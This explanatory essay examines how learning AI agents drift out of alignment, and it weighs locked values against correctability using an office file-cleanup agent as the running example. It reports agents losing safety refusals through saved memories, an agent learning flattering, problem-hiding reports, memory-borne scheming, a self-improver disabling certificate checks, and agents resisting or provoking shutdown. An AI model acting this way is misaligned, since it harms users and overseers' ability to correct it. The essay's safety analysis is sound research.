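We can treat the office agent's next action as the thing it predicts. Suppose the original agent would check for a backup with probability 0.9 and delete immediately with probability 0.1. If training changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.04. If it changes them to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.51. The second change is four times as large, but its divergence is more than eleven times as large, so the penalty is light for small changes and strongly discourages large ones.

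In tests on two of the models, a stronger penalty generally meant less change:

| β | Average change | Scores that clearly changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 points | 32 of 112 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 of 112 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 points | 27 of 112 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 points | 13 of 112 |

The penalty also limits improvements, since it measures only distance from the original. If the original agent paid no attention to sole copies, a strong penalty would make it harder to teach the agent to protect them.

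Bach and colleagues left the training method alone and chose the training examples more carefully. For each example, they calculated the size of the *gradient*, which indicates how strongly that example would push the model's weights. They then trained models on 3,000 ordinary, harmless instructions with large, middle-sized or randomly chosen gradients, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded:

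| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Middle-sized gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The examples with the largest gradients often called for very short answers where the model would normally have written longer ones. So a harmless example can weaken safety because of its format. Capping the size of each update, a standard technique, wasn't enough to prevent this.

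The full method first discards examples on which the model's error is unusually high or low, then keeps the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. After a series of four tasks, harmful requests succeeded 6.0% of the time with this method, 11.8% with random selection and 16.6% with the ordinary baseline. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients lowered the rate to 3.0%, but the model did 1.8 points worse on the tasks.

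A correction that contradicts an agent's habits would probably have a large gradient, so the method's filter might discard the example that could teach the agent about sole copies.

### How a shortcut becomes a rule

An agent can also drift without any change to its weights. Suppose the office agent checks 30 old folders for backups in January before deleting them. All 30 have one, and the checks take an hour. The agent writes a note: "Backup checks on old folders found no problems. Skip them to save time." In February it follows the note, finishes early and gets no complaints, so it adds that skipping the checks works. In March it follows the note again and deletes the 2015 contracts, which have no backup.

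Each step looks reasonable on its own, but after 30 folders without a problem, Laplace's rule still gives about a 3% chance that the next one is different. In the earlier folder calculation, deleting without asking made sense only if that chance was below 0.5%. The February clean-up also added less evidence than the agent thought, because the agent had stopped checking and could no longer find out whether a check was needed.

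*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar shortcut in an experiment with mathematics problems. An agent could use a coding tool, which deducted 0.7 from its reward, or reason without it, which deducted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 on a simple problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool's extra deduction of 0.5 is therefore worthwhile on a simple problem only if the tool raises the chance of success by at least 42 percentage points, but on a hard problem 10 points are enough. Skipping the tool is thus usually sensible on simple problems but often a mistake on hard ones.

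Agents built up a history of simple problems and then faced hard ones. One version of the model Qwen3-4B had been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded using the tool. Over five rounds, its tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The version without this training ended at 50.3%, so the extra training left the model worse off once it had learned the shortcut. GPT-4.1-mini's tool use fell less, from 58.6% to 47.1%.

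Notes from harmless work can also make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B do three rounds of ordinary software tasks and save the strategies it learned. Before the tasks, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the saved strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

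*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) offers a likely explanation. It reports a manual review of cases in which a retrieved memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one. The memories mostly reinforced how to carry out a task, not when to hold back. For example, instructions for lighting something may be harmless in one household task and dangerous in another. An office agent's notes would probably have the same bias, because the agent would save the procedure from a finished clean-up but might write nothing about a folder it rightly left alone.

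*TAME* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a benchmark covering mathematics, science, coding and tool use. As agents learned from more tasks, they generally performed better but became less trustworthy, even though none of the tasks were malicious.

Saved tools and procedures can have the same problem. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a tool to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can identify a patient. In another experiment, an automatic search for a better coding workflow selected one that makes three attempts and combines them. This seemingly harmless change cut the refusal rate from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the final step tended to favour the most detailed answer, even when it was the most harmful.

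### Learning to please

Feedback can cause drift if people reward something other than good work. Suppose the office manager rates every clean-up. One month the agent reports that it freed 200 gigabytes without any problems, and gets five stars. The next month it lists twelve folders it is unsure about, and the manager, who has to read the list, gives it three. The agent learns to write short, confident reports. The manager then hears about fewer problems and gives higher ratings, even if the work is getting worse.

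Alexander Pan and colleagues warned in 2024 that feedback loops like this can form while people are using a language model, without any retraining. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, describes how one might develop in a long relationship with an assistant. The assistant responds to the user's message and to what it infers from earlier conversations. If the user approves of a reply, both the reply and the approval inform the next inference, and eventually this history can outweigh the message. In Yao's example, an exhausted user repeatedly refuses to finish a report, and the assistant treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to finish it. The user gives in, is pleased with the result and trusts the assistant more.

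Yao presents this as a conceptual framework, not an experiment, and assumes that assistants choose the replies most likely to keep people talking. That may be true of some products, but not of language models in general.

The experimental evidence is more limited, but it also suggests that learning on the job can make a well-behaved system worse. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent's behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

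They also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which some action had usually been well received. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often repeated that action when it harmed the user or the business. In one case, an agent that had learned to reassure patients told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the histories, none of the models gave an unsafe answer. But the researchers designed the histories to encourage repeating the action, so the results don't show how often real feedback would have this effect. The same limitation applies to *MemEvoBench* (2026), which reports that biased user feedback makes agents less safe, and that unsafe behaviour falls substantially when agents work without their prepared memories.

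### Does drift keep to a timetable?

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, passes on a more precise claim, that drift behaves like diffusion and becomes noticeable after about 1,000 interactions. In diffusion, many small random steps gradually carry something away from its starting point. If each step has size s, the typical distance after n steps is

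distance ≈ s × √n.

If each step has size s and people notice drift only beyond a distance d, they will typically notice it after (d/s)² steps. Halving the step size would therefore raise 1,000 interactions to 4,000. Even if this model of drift were right, the figure of 1,000 would apply only to agents with the same step size, judged by the same threshold.

Chu credits the claim to Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*. But the main text of that paper makes a simpler argument about summaries, with no diffusion model or simulation. Each time an agent rewrites a memory, it may distort it slightly, so that "I like mild spicy food" becomes "likes spicy food" and later "loves very spicy food". If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T rewrites is at most T × ε. This upper bound does not predict the actual error, and it grows in proportion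 to T instead of √T.

*Agent Drift* (2026) reports a simulation of 847 workflows, and the results contradict the claim. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and then accelerated, whereas diffusion slows down. These results depend on the assumptions built into the simulation, so they are not a good guide to when a real agent needs checking.

Experiments with real models suggest that what an agent encounters matters more than how long it has been running. A single well-received refund seems to have triggered the collapse in the customer service experiment. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) describes agents defending an assigned opinion on a disputed policy. Without hearing from others, every agent in the five models tested kept to its side for 20 rounds. When they discussed the issue,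 GPT-4.1 agents stayed in separate camps, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agents abandoned theirs. Changing one's mind after hearing an argument isn't necessarily bad behaviour, but here the discussion caused the change, not the passing of time. An office would do better to test its agent after an unusual job or a surprising rating than to wait for the thousandth interaction.

### Does memory change what an agent is aligned with?

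Developers usually test a model's alignment before they release it. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that this won't be enough for agents that remember. A person who couldn't form new memories would struggle to do most office jobs, so companies have a strong economic reason to give agents lasting memory. Such agents will accumulate new beliefs and habits, which may change their effective alignment, meaning how they behave in practice, after testing, even if the underlying model stays the same.

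Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a more worrying possibility. An AI system might scheme against its developers only occasionally at first, then consistently because of what it has written in its long-term memory. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance in each session of writing a harmful note that affects every later session. After 1,000 sessions, the chance that it has written at least one such note is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, whereas without memory only about one session in a thousand would go wrong.

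One objection is that the model decides what notes to write and how to use them. A well-intentioned model might notice a bad note, ignore it, and write reminders to keep behaving well. The calculation above assumes it never does this. But the agents in the experiments on shortcuts and refusals didn't correct themselves reliably, and a note like "skip backup checks on old folders" doesn't look like a threat to a model's values. Newer models may be better at spotting such notes, though the opinion experiment suggests some of them are also easier to influence.

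Memory can also improve an agent's alignment by preserving what it learns from complaints and corrections. Herd's argument is compatible with this, since it implies only that alignment may change, not that it must get worse.

Another objection is that notes are easier to inspect and correct than weights, so memory is one of the safer ways for an agent to learn, provided somebody reads them. Overall, the experiments support Herd's claim that memory can change behaviour without changing the model. They don't show that today's agents develop new long-term goals this way, and few researchers have followed an agent through months of real work.

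### Reviewing memory and rolling it back

The cheapest countermeasure is to tell the agent not to rely too much on its memory. Shao and colleagues added an instruction to treat memories as references and make an independent decision in each case:

| Measure | Before learning | After learning | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused requests for harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

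In the cases about pleasing feedback, the same approach reduced unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. These gains are useful for one added instruction, but they recovered only about a quarter to two fifths of what the agents had lost.

Lam and colleagues propose checking each new memory before the agent saves it and rejecting any that contradicts a protected set of core facts. Their design also keeps a permanent log of the original events, and a regular offline review corrects the working memory against this log. If the review happens every N rewrites and removes nearly all the accumulated error, the error can't grow much beyond N × ε, however long the agent runs. With an ε of 0.0005, for example, the ceiling after 1,000 rewrites would be 0.5 without reviews and close to 0.025 with a review every 50 rewrites.

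Lam and colleagues haven't tested this design, and it seems better suited to catching distorted facts than bad lessons. The log would show that the user had asked for mild food, but its record of 30 backed-up folders would seem to support the note about skipping checks. That note also doesn't contradict a core fact such as "the legal department owns the contracts". Stricter checks might catch it, but the researchers acknowledge that such checks can also block legitimate updates, such as a user's new address.

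Regular reviews would also help in Redwood Research's scenario. If a review every 50 sessions caught all harmful notes, the chance of one being present just before a review would be about 5%, compared with 63% after 1,000 sessions without reviews. Attackers can also tamper with an agent's memory, so companies need to control who can write to it as well as review what it contains.

If a review comes too late, the company can restore an earlier version of the memory (*roll back*). Shao and colleagues recommend logging every change an agent makes to itself and marking versions that have passed safety tests, but they didn't measure how well this works. Rolling back is easy if the problem started yesterday. But if the office agent began skipping backup checks in January and nobody notices until November, restoring the December notes also removes ten months of useful lessons. The company could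 save the later notes separately and restore them one at a time, running the same tests after each. However, the note that caused the trouble would still pass if none of the tests included a sole copy.

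## Which parts of a learning system should be fixed, and who may correct it?

An agent that can rewrite its own notes might also be able to rewrite its goals, or the tests meant to catch its mistakes. An obvious precaution is to let the office agent learn whatever it can about the shared drive but prevent it from changing its goals. AERA's designers took this precaution in 2013, and one of them, Bas Steunebrink, later tried to work out how such a system could acquire good values.

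### AERA's locked motivations

AERA can rewrite its knowledge, but Nivel and colleagues don't let it rewrite the part that manages its motivations, because it might then escape the constraints its designers imposed. As Schmidhuber explains in *Gödel Machines*, the Gödel machine has no such protected part, so the safety of its goals depends entirely on the proofs it requires before it rewrites itself.

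Outsiders have limited influence over AERA too. An operator can instruct it only indirectly, and AERA evaluates the instruction using its current knowledge, as a human would. Nivel and colleagues also require it to keep working throughout its mission without its designers reprogramming it or redefining its task.

This arrangement makes sense if an agent with access to its own motivations might weaken them, if locking the constraints keeps them effective, and if the constraints were right to begin with.

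It is reasonable to worry that an agent will weaken its own motivations, but an agent with a single goal has little reason to delete that goal. If the office agent cares only about freeing space, a future version without that goal would free less. The danger is greater when an agent has several drives. If a drive to avoid complaints slows down every clean-up, the agent could free more space by removing that drive. It could also damage a drive by accident.

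A lock may not keep the constraints effective. When AERA is overloaded, it can lower a drive's priority, and even a drive with a fixed weight works through models that AERA has learned. In the earlier example, the drive to avoid complaints gave a likelihood of 0.216 to the sub-goal of asking colleagues about their drafts. If colleagues start complaining about being asked, the reliability of one model behind that figure might fall from 0.9 to 0.3. The likelihood would then drop to 0.072, as it would if someone cut the drive's weight to a third, even though the weight hasn't changed.

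The agent's understanding of a locked rule can also change, even when the rule's wording stays the same. Suppose the rule is "never delete the only copy of a document", and the agent comes to believe that the server copies everything each night. It concludes that the drive holds no sole copies, so the rule no longer prevents any deletion there. If the nightly copy skips the legal department's folder, the agent can delete the only copies of the contracts.

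A system that cannot delete a drive may still be able to bypass it, for example by altering its own hardware. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016) acknowledge this in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, and they don't think careful programming can prevent it.

Finally, locking a system's drives also locks in anything the designers left out. If nobody wrote a drive about sole copies, AERA can learn to protect them only as a way to serve some other drive. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber similarly object that a system that proves its changes correct might perfectly optimise a flawed utility function. The same objection applies to a flawed set of locked drives.

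An advantage of indirect instruction is that a stranger who emails the agent to delete the legal folder can't simply take control of it. But AERA also perceives the manager's order to stop as just an event, and obeys only if its models connect obedience with one of its drives. People can still unplug the computer, and a system that can work without its designers doesn't have to refuse their help. Even so, the design as described gives an authorised correction no more force than a persuasive request.

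### Learning in small, reversible steps

Steunebrink calls AERA an example of *experience-based AI*, or EXPAI, a class of systems that change themselves in small steps and judge each change by its results. In a January 2017 talk, he says these changes should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible.

Suppose the office agent considers skipping backup checks on old installers. A fine-grained change would cover only those installers and leave the rest of the clean-up procedure alone. Because the change is additive, the existing backup rule stays in memory. Like any new model in AERA, the new rule has little influence until it has a good record. If it does badly, the agent can go back to the old rule.

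In his 2016 talk *About Understanding and Values*, Steunebrink adds that knowledge should be separate from goals, and that the agent can't modify the controller that combines the two to choose actions. He argues that such a system will keep improving if the world has regularities it can exploit and isn't too deceptive, but that its eventual behavior depends on its requirements and experience. An agent could therefore improve in this sense for years just by getting better at freeing gigabytes.

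For this reason, Steunebrink puts much of the responsibility for good behaviour on the agent's teachers. They would alternate lessons with tests of how well the agent understands each constraint. He orders the signs of understanding from weakest to strongest: predicting something, achieving goals that involve it, explaining it, and recreating it. For sole copies, the agent might predict which deletions would lose a document for good, plan a clean-up that loses none, and then explain the plan to the manager. To show the deepest understanding, it might build a practice drive in which some files look like duplicates but aren't.

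An agent could understand which deletions the lawyers would regret and make them anyway, so Steunebrink wants tests that combine a task with pressure, consequences and a stakeholder (someone the result affects). One such test, run on a copy of the drive, might give the agent an hour to free another 20 gigabytes when the only large files left are the legal department's contracts. An agent that protects sole copies only when it has plenty of time would fail.

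The 2016 talk presented an argument but no results. AERA's interviews showed that a system can learn a skill in small steps, but they didn't test whether it would keep to an ethical constraint under pressure.

### The case against relying on proof

Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, gives three objections to proving that a self-improving system will stay safe. Proofs rest on simplified assumptions about the world and the constraints people want to impose. Finding a change that is both useful and provably good takes either great foresight or an impractically large search. And a system that relies on proofs runs into a logical obstacle called Löb's theorem.

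The obstacle arises when an agent tries to prove that it can trust a later version of itself. Let T be a formal system of reasoning, and P any statement it can express. Löb's theorem states:

If T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can prove P.

Suppose the office agent could upgrade to a new version that uses the same system of reasoning and deletes a folder only after proving that the deletion is safe. Before switching, the current agent tries to prove that everything the new version proves is true. Let P be "deleting the contracts is safe". If the current agent can prove "if the new version proves P, then P is true", then by Löb's theorem it can already prove P without checking any files. The same reasoning applies to every other statement, so an agent that could prove that everything its successor proves is true could also prove any false statement, and its proofs would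 be worthless.

An agent can avoid this problem by approving only a successor that uses a weaker system of reasoning, but that successor could approve only one with a still weaker system, and so on. This is why Kumar remarks that such systems progressively lose trust in their future selves. Löb's theorem rules out only this general kind of trust, though. An agent can still prove specific facts about a specific program, such as that a script never changes files outside one folder.

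Finding proofs also becomes less of a problem as machines get better at it. The objection about assumptions is more lasting, because even a perfect proof that a new version frees more space would imply nothing about contracts.

A defender of proof can reply that tests don't cover unforeseen situations either. By the rule of thumb used earlier for AERA's interviews, the office agent would have to pass 600 independent tests before we could be reasonably confident that its failure rate was below 0.5%. Even then, the result would apply only to the version tested and to situations like those in the tests. A proof at least covers every case that meets its assumptions.

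Experience can also lead a system to make the wrong change. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues describe an experiment with Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of improvement. Some of the benchmark tasks used self-signed security certificates, which fail the usual check that a website is genuine. The first agent added a lasting instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after the system kept improving itself on a clean benchmark. The instruction persisted even though it was a small addition that someone could have deleted.

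Proof and testing suit different parts of the agent. A developer could try to prove that nothing the agent learns can alter the stop command, because that is a precise claim about a small program. Nobody can state "the agent respects what people care about" precisely enough to prove it, so the developer has to rely on tests and limit the damage from any mistakes they miss.

### Values that settle

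Someone still has to decide what happens when a test exposes a bad goal. In his 2016 talk, Steunebrink says people must be able to update the system's requirements while it is running, but he also wants its values to become stable and hard to change. The system can't delete constraints. It readily accepts new ones from people during a sensitive period early in its life, then gradually becomes less open to new constraints. Steunebrink calls a constraint a value once the system's understanding of it has settled.

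Steunebrink expects values to settle because the agent's knowledge is interconnected. An office agent that has learned to protect sole copies will have linked that rule to what it knows about backups, lawsuits and colleagues' reactions. Dropping the rule would contradict much of this knowledge. Since inconsistent plans tend to fail, and the agent discards knowledge that leads to failure, he expects its knowledge to become more consistent over time.

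Consistency doesn't guarantee good values, though. An agent could build an equally coherent body of knowledge around the idea that old files are clutter, and the same links that keep a good value from being corrupted would then make this bad one hard to correct.

Steunebrink wants a mature agent to withstand interference from other machines, from its own changes and from people. It should keep its values even if someone assigns it a task that violates them, on purpose or by accident. He doesn't want to rely on human control. In the 2017 talk, he argues that whoever controls a powerful entity must be at least as powerful, so an AI that far surpasses people can be safe only if it controls itself. Its teachers must therefore finish teaching it before a "deadline of control", when it becomes able to stop people from pressing the off switch, by force or by persuasion.

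The claim about power is too strong as a general rule, since a passenger can stop a train by pulling a cord. The claim is more plausible for a machine that is trying to keep people away from the cord. Carlsmith (2025) is more optimistic, arguing in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with very alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If so, its teachers may not need to give it humanlike values before the deadline.

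We can partly reconcile changeable requirements with stable values by separating the task from the standing constraints. The manager could then change the target from 200 gigabytes to 100 without changing the rule about sole copies. But in the 2017 talk, Steunebrink says that ethical bounds may also be unknown in advance and change over time. Suppose a court orders the company to erase a former employee's records, and the drive holds the only copy. An agent whose rule has become fixed might refuse. But if anyone can revise the rule at any time, a manager could revise it to delete complaints made against them.

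### The case for correctability

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system *corrigible*, or correctable, if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have an incentive by default to resist. For example, an agent rewarded only for the gigabytes it frees (R = g) would expect to free fewer if someone added a penalty for lost contracts, so the correction would be a mistake by the standard of its current reward.

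*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the same problem in agents that learn their values. An agent's current values can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the process. This complicates Steunebrink's proposal, because an agent that values keeping its values has the incentive that Soares and colleagues hope to remove.

Researchers have studied the simple case of a shutdown button. The agent should shut down safely when someone presses the button, and have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. It should also make sure that any new version of itself, or any system it builds, responds to the button. One approach is *utility indifference*, which *Forum digest* (2015) describes as adding rewards so that the agent gets the same utility whether or not people change its goals.

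Suppose the office agent expects to score 200 if it finishes the clean-up and 0 if someone stops it. Adding 200 points for being stopped makes the two outcomes equal. With a bonus of 150, the agent would gain by preventing a stop, and with 250 it would gain by provoking one, perhaps by threatening to delete the payroll. The bonus therefore has to match the score the agent expects at each moment if it isn't stopped.

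Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds that the agent should want to preserve the switch and its function, even if it can modify itself. A simple bonus doesn't achieve this. If the stop command depends on an obscure program that takes up 2 gigabytes, an indifferent agent gains 2 points by deleting it and loses nothing. Soares and colleagues found that no proposal met all their conditions, and they called even this simple problem "wide-open". An agent might also defer because it is uncertain about what people want, but this reason weakens as it becomes more confident.

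The best argument for correctability is that designers don't have to get everything else right first. Nayebi (2026) describes correctability as a more neutral target than a specification of all human values, since the system only has to remain open to correction, shutdown or modification if it goes wrong. For example, if nobody thought to include a rule about sole copies in January, the company could add one in June.

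The best argument for settled values is that a correctable agent is no better than the people who control it. An agent that always accepts correction would obey a dishonest executive who ordered it to destroy evidence, or a thief who had stolen an administrator's password.

A rough comparison shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the chance that an agent's values are seriously flawed, and d the chance that, if they are, people notice and fix them in time. Let q be the chance that its values are sound but someone with authority corrupts them. If all these failures are equally bad, an agent with settled values fails with probability p, while a correctable one fails with probability p(1 − d) + q. Correctability is therefore better when

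p × d > q.

If p is 30%, d is 50% and q is 5%, the correctable agent fails 20% of the time instead of 30%. These numbers are made up, but p is probably high today because designers often leave values out. A company can reduce q by requiring two people to approve any change to the agent's values. However, correctability loses most of its advantage if people rarely notice flaws.

The two sides conflict less if we distinguish *refusing* a task from *resisting* correction. The office agent could refuse to delete the complaints and explain why, but still let authorised people stop it, retrain it or hand the job to someone else. This would satisfy Steunebrink's wish for an agent that won't carry out a task that violates its values, but not his wish for one that protects those values against human interference. Giving up that protection seems right for now. It does mean that a dishonest executive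 can still get the complaints deleted another way, so the company needs safeguards outside the agent.

### Where developers stand

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft published on 14 September, favours letting people correct AI systems. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the draft would require Microsoft's models never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand. Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026) adds that the draft bars the models from hiding their reasoning, since people need to see flaws in order to correct them.

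The draft also treats any violation of the code as a failure, whatever else the model achieves. An agent with a reward like R = g − c × p can make up for a likely offence by freeing enough gigabytes, but under Microsoft's rule, an office agent that ignored an order to stop would fail even if it then freed all 200 gigabytes. The rule helps only with violations that the code covers and somebody detects. For example, an agent that deletes the contracts because nobody mentioned them may not have resisted or hidden anything.

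Months earlier, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) had listed loss of control among the dangers for which the company tests its most advanced models. It defines this as a model undermining human control until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. The code gives the model a rule against undermining human control in this way.

BNN Bloomberg reports that Microsoft also asserts that its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. On that view, correcting a model can't wrong it. Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain whether Claude can develop sentience or moral status. A company that shares this uncertainty may still insist on correcting its models, but it has more reason to consider how it does so.

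Microsoft published the code as a draft, asked for public comments over six weeks, and planned to train models on it afterwards. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page document is meant to guide development from 2027. It will therefore be some time before anyone can test whether models trained on it accept correction, and whether they still do after months of learning on the job. The same question applies to OpenAI's and Anthropic's standards.

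Pu, Gao and colleagues explain why learning could undo such a rule even if training instils it. They describe a learner as

h = A(B, E),

where E is its experience and h the behaviour that the learning system A derives from it. B is the *inductive bias*, the set of preferences by which the learner chooses between policies that fit the same experience. For the office agent, E might be its past clean-ups, and B might include a preference for rules about file age over rules about file type. In recursive self-improvement, the system also revises B, and even the *update function* U that determines how B changes.

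Letting a system change U is riskier than letting it add notes, because changes to the method of improvement can affect how people correct the system. If the office agent can rewrite its offline review, it might drop the step that compares its notes with the original records to save time, which would make later mistakes harder to find. Pu, Gao and colleagues warn that a system able to modify its auditing or rollback procedures may undermine oversight. They want developers to reassess their tests and safeguards whenever the method of improvement changes, and argue that changes to behavioural requirements need authorisation.

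For the office agent, a sensible division would be as follows:

| Part of the system | May the agent change it alone? | Who authorises changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and methods, such as where backups are | Yes, with a log that people can check and reverse | Nobody in advance |
| The current task, such as 200 gigabytes by Friday | No | The manager |
| Standing constraints, such as keeping sole copies | No, but it can propose changes | The records and legal departments together |
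| The weights of its goals, and the thresholds below which it ignores them | No | The developer, after new tests |
| The learning method, tests, logs, rollback and stop command | No | The developer and the company's security staff |

This division leaves the agent free to learn most of what it needs for the job. It also lets people add a forgotten value without letting the manager remove an inconvenient one. But the agent could gradually change what it takes "sole copy" to mean, because it learns the relevant facts on its own. The tests therefore have to check both that each constraint's wording is intact and how the agent applies the constraint to new files.

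Researchers have little evidence about how well any such arrangement lasts. In their survey, Pu, Gao and colleagues find that studies of systems that reuse a revised method of improvement concentrate on gains in ability, and that few also measure whether the system still keeps to its constraints and whether people can still intervene effectively. They also cite a finding that little evidence exists on what happens when people repair a system and then let it resume learning. A company could test this by correcting its office agent, letting it carry out another six months of clean-ups on a copy of the drive, and then checking whether the correction had held and the stop command still worked.
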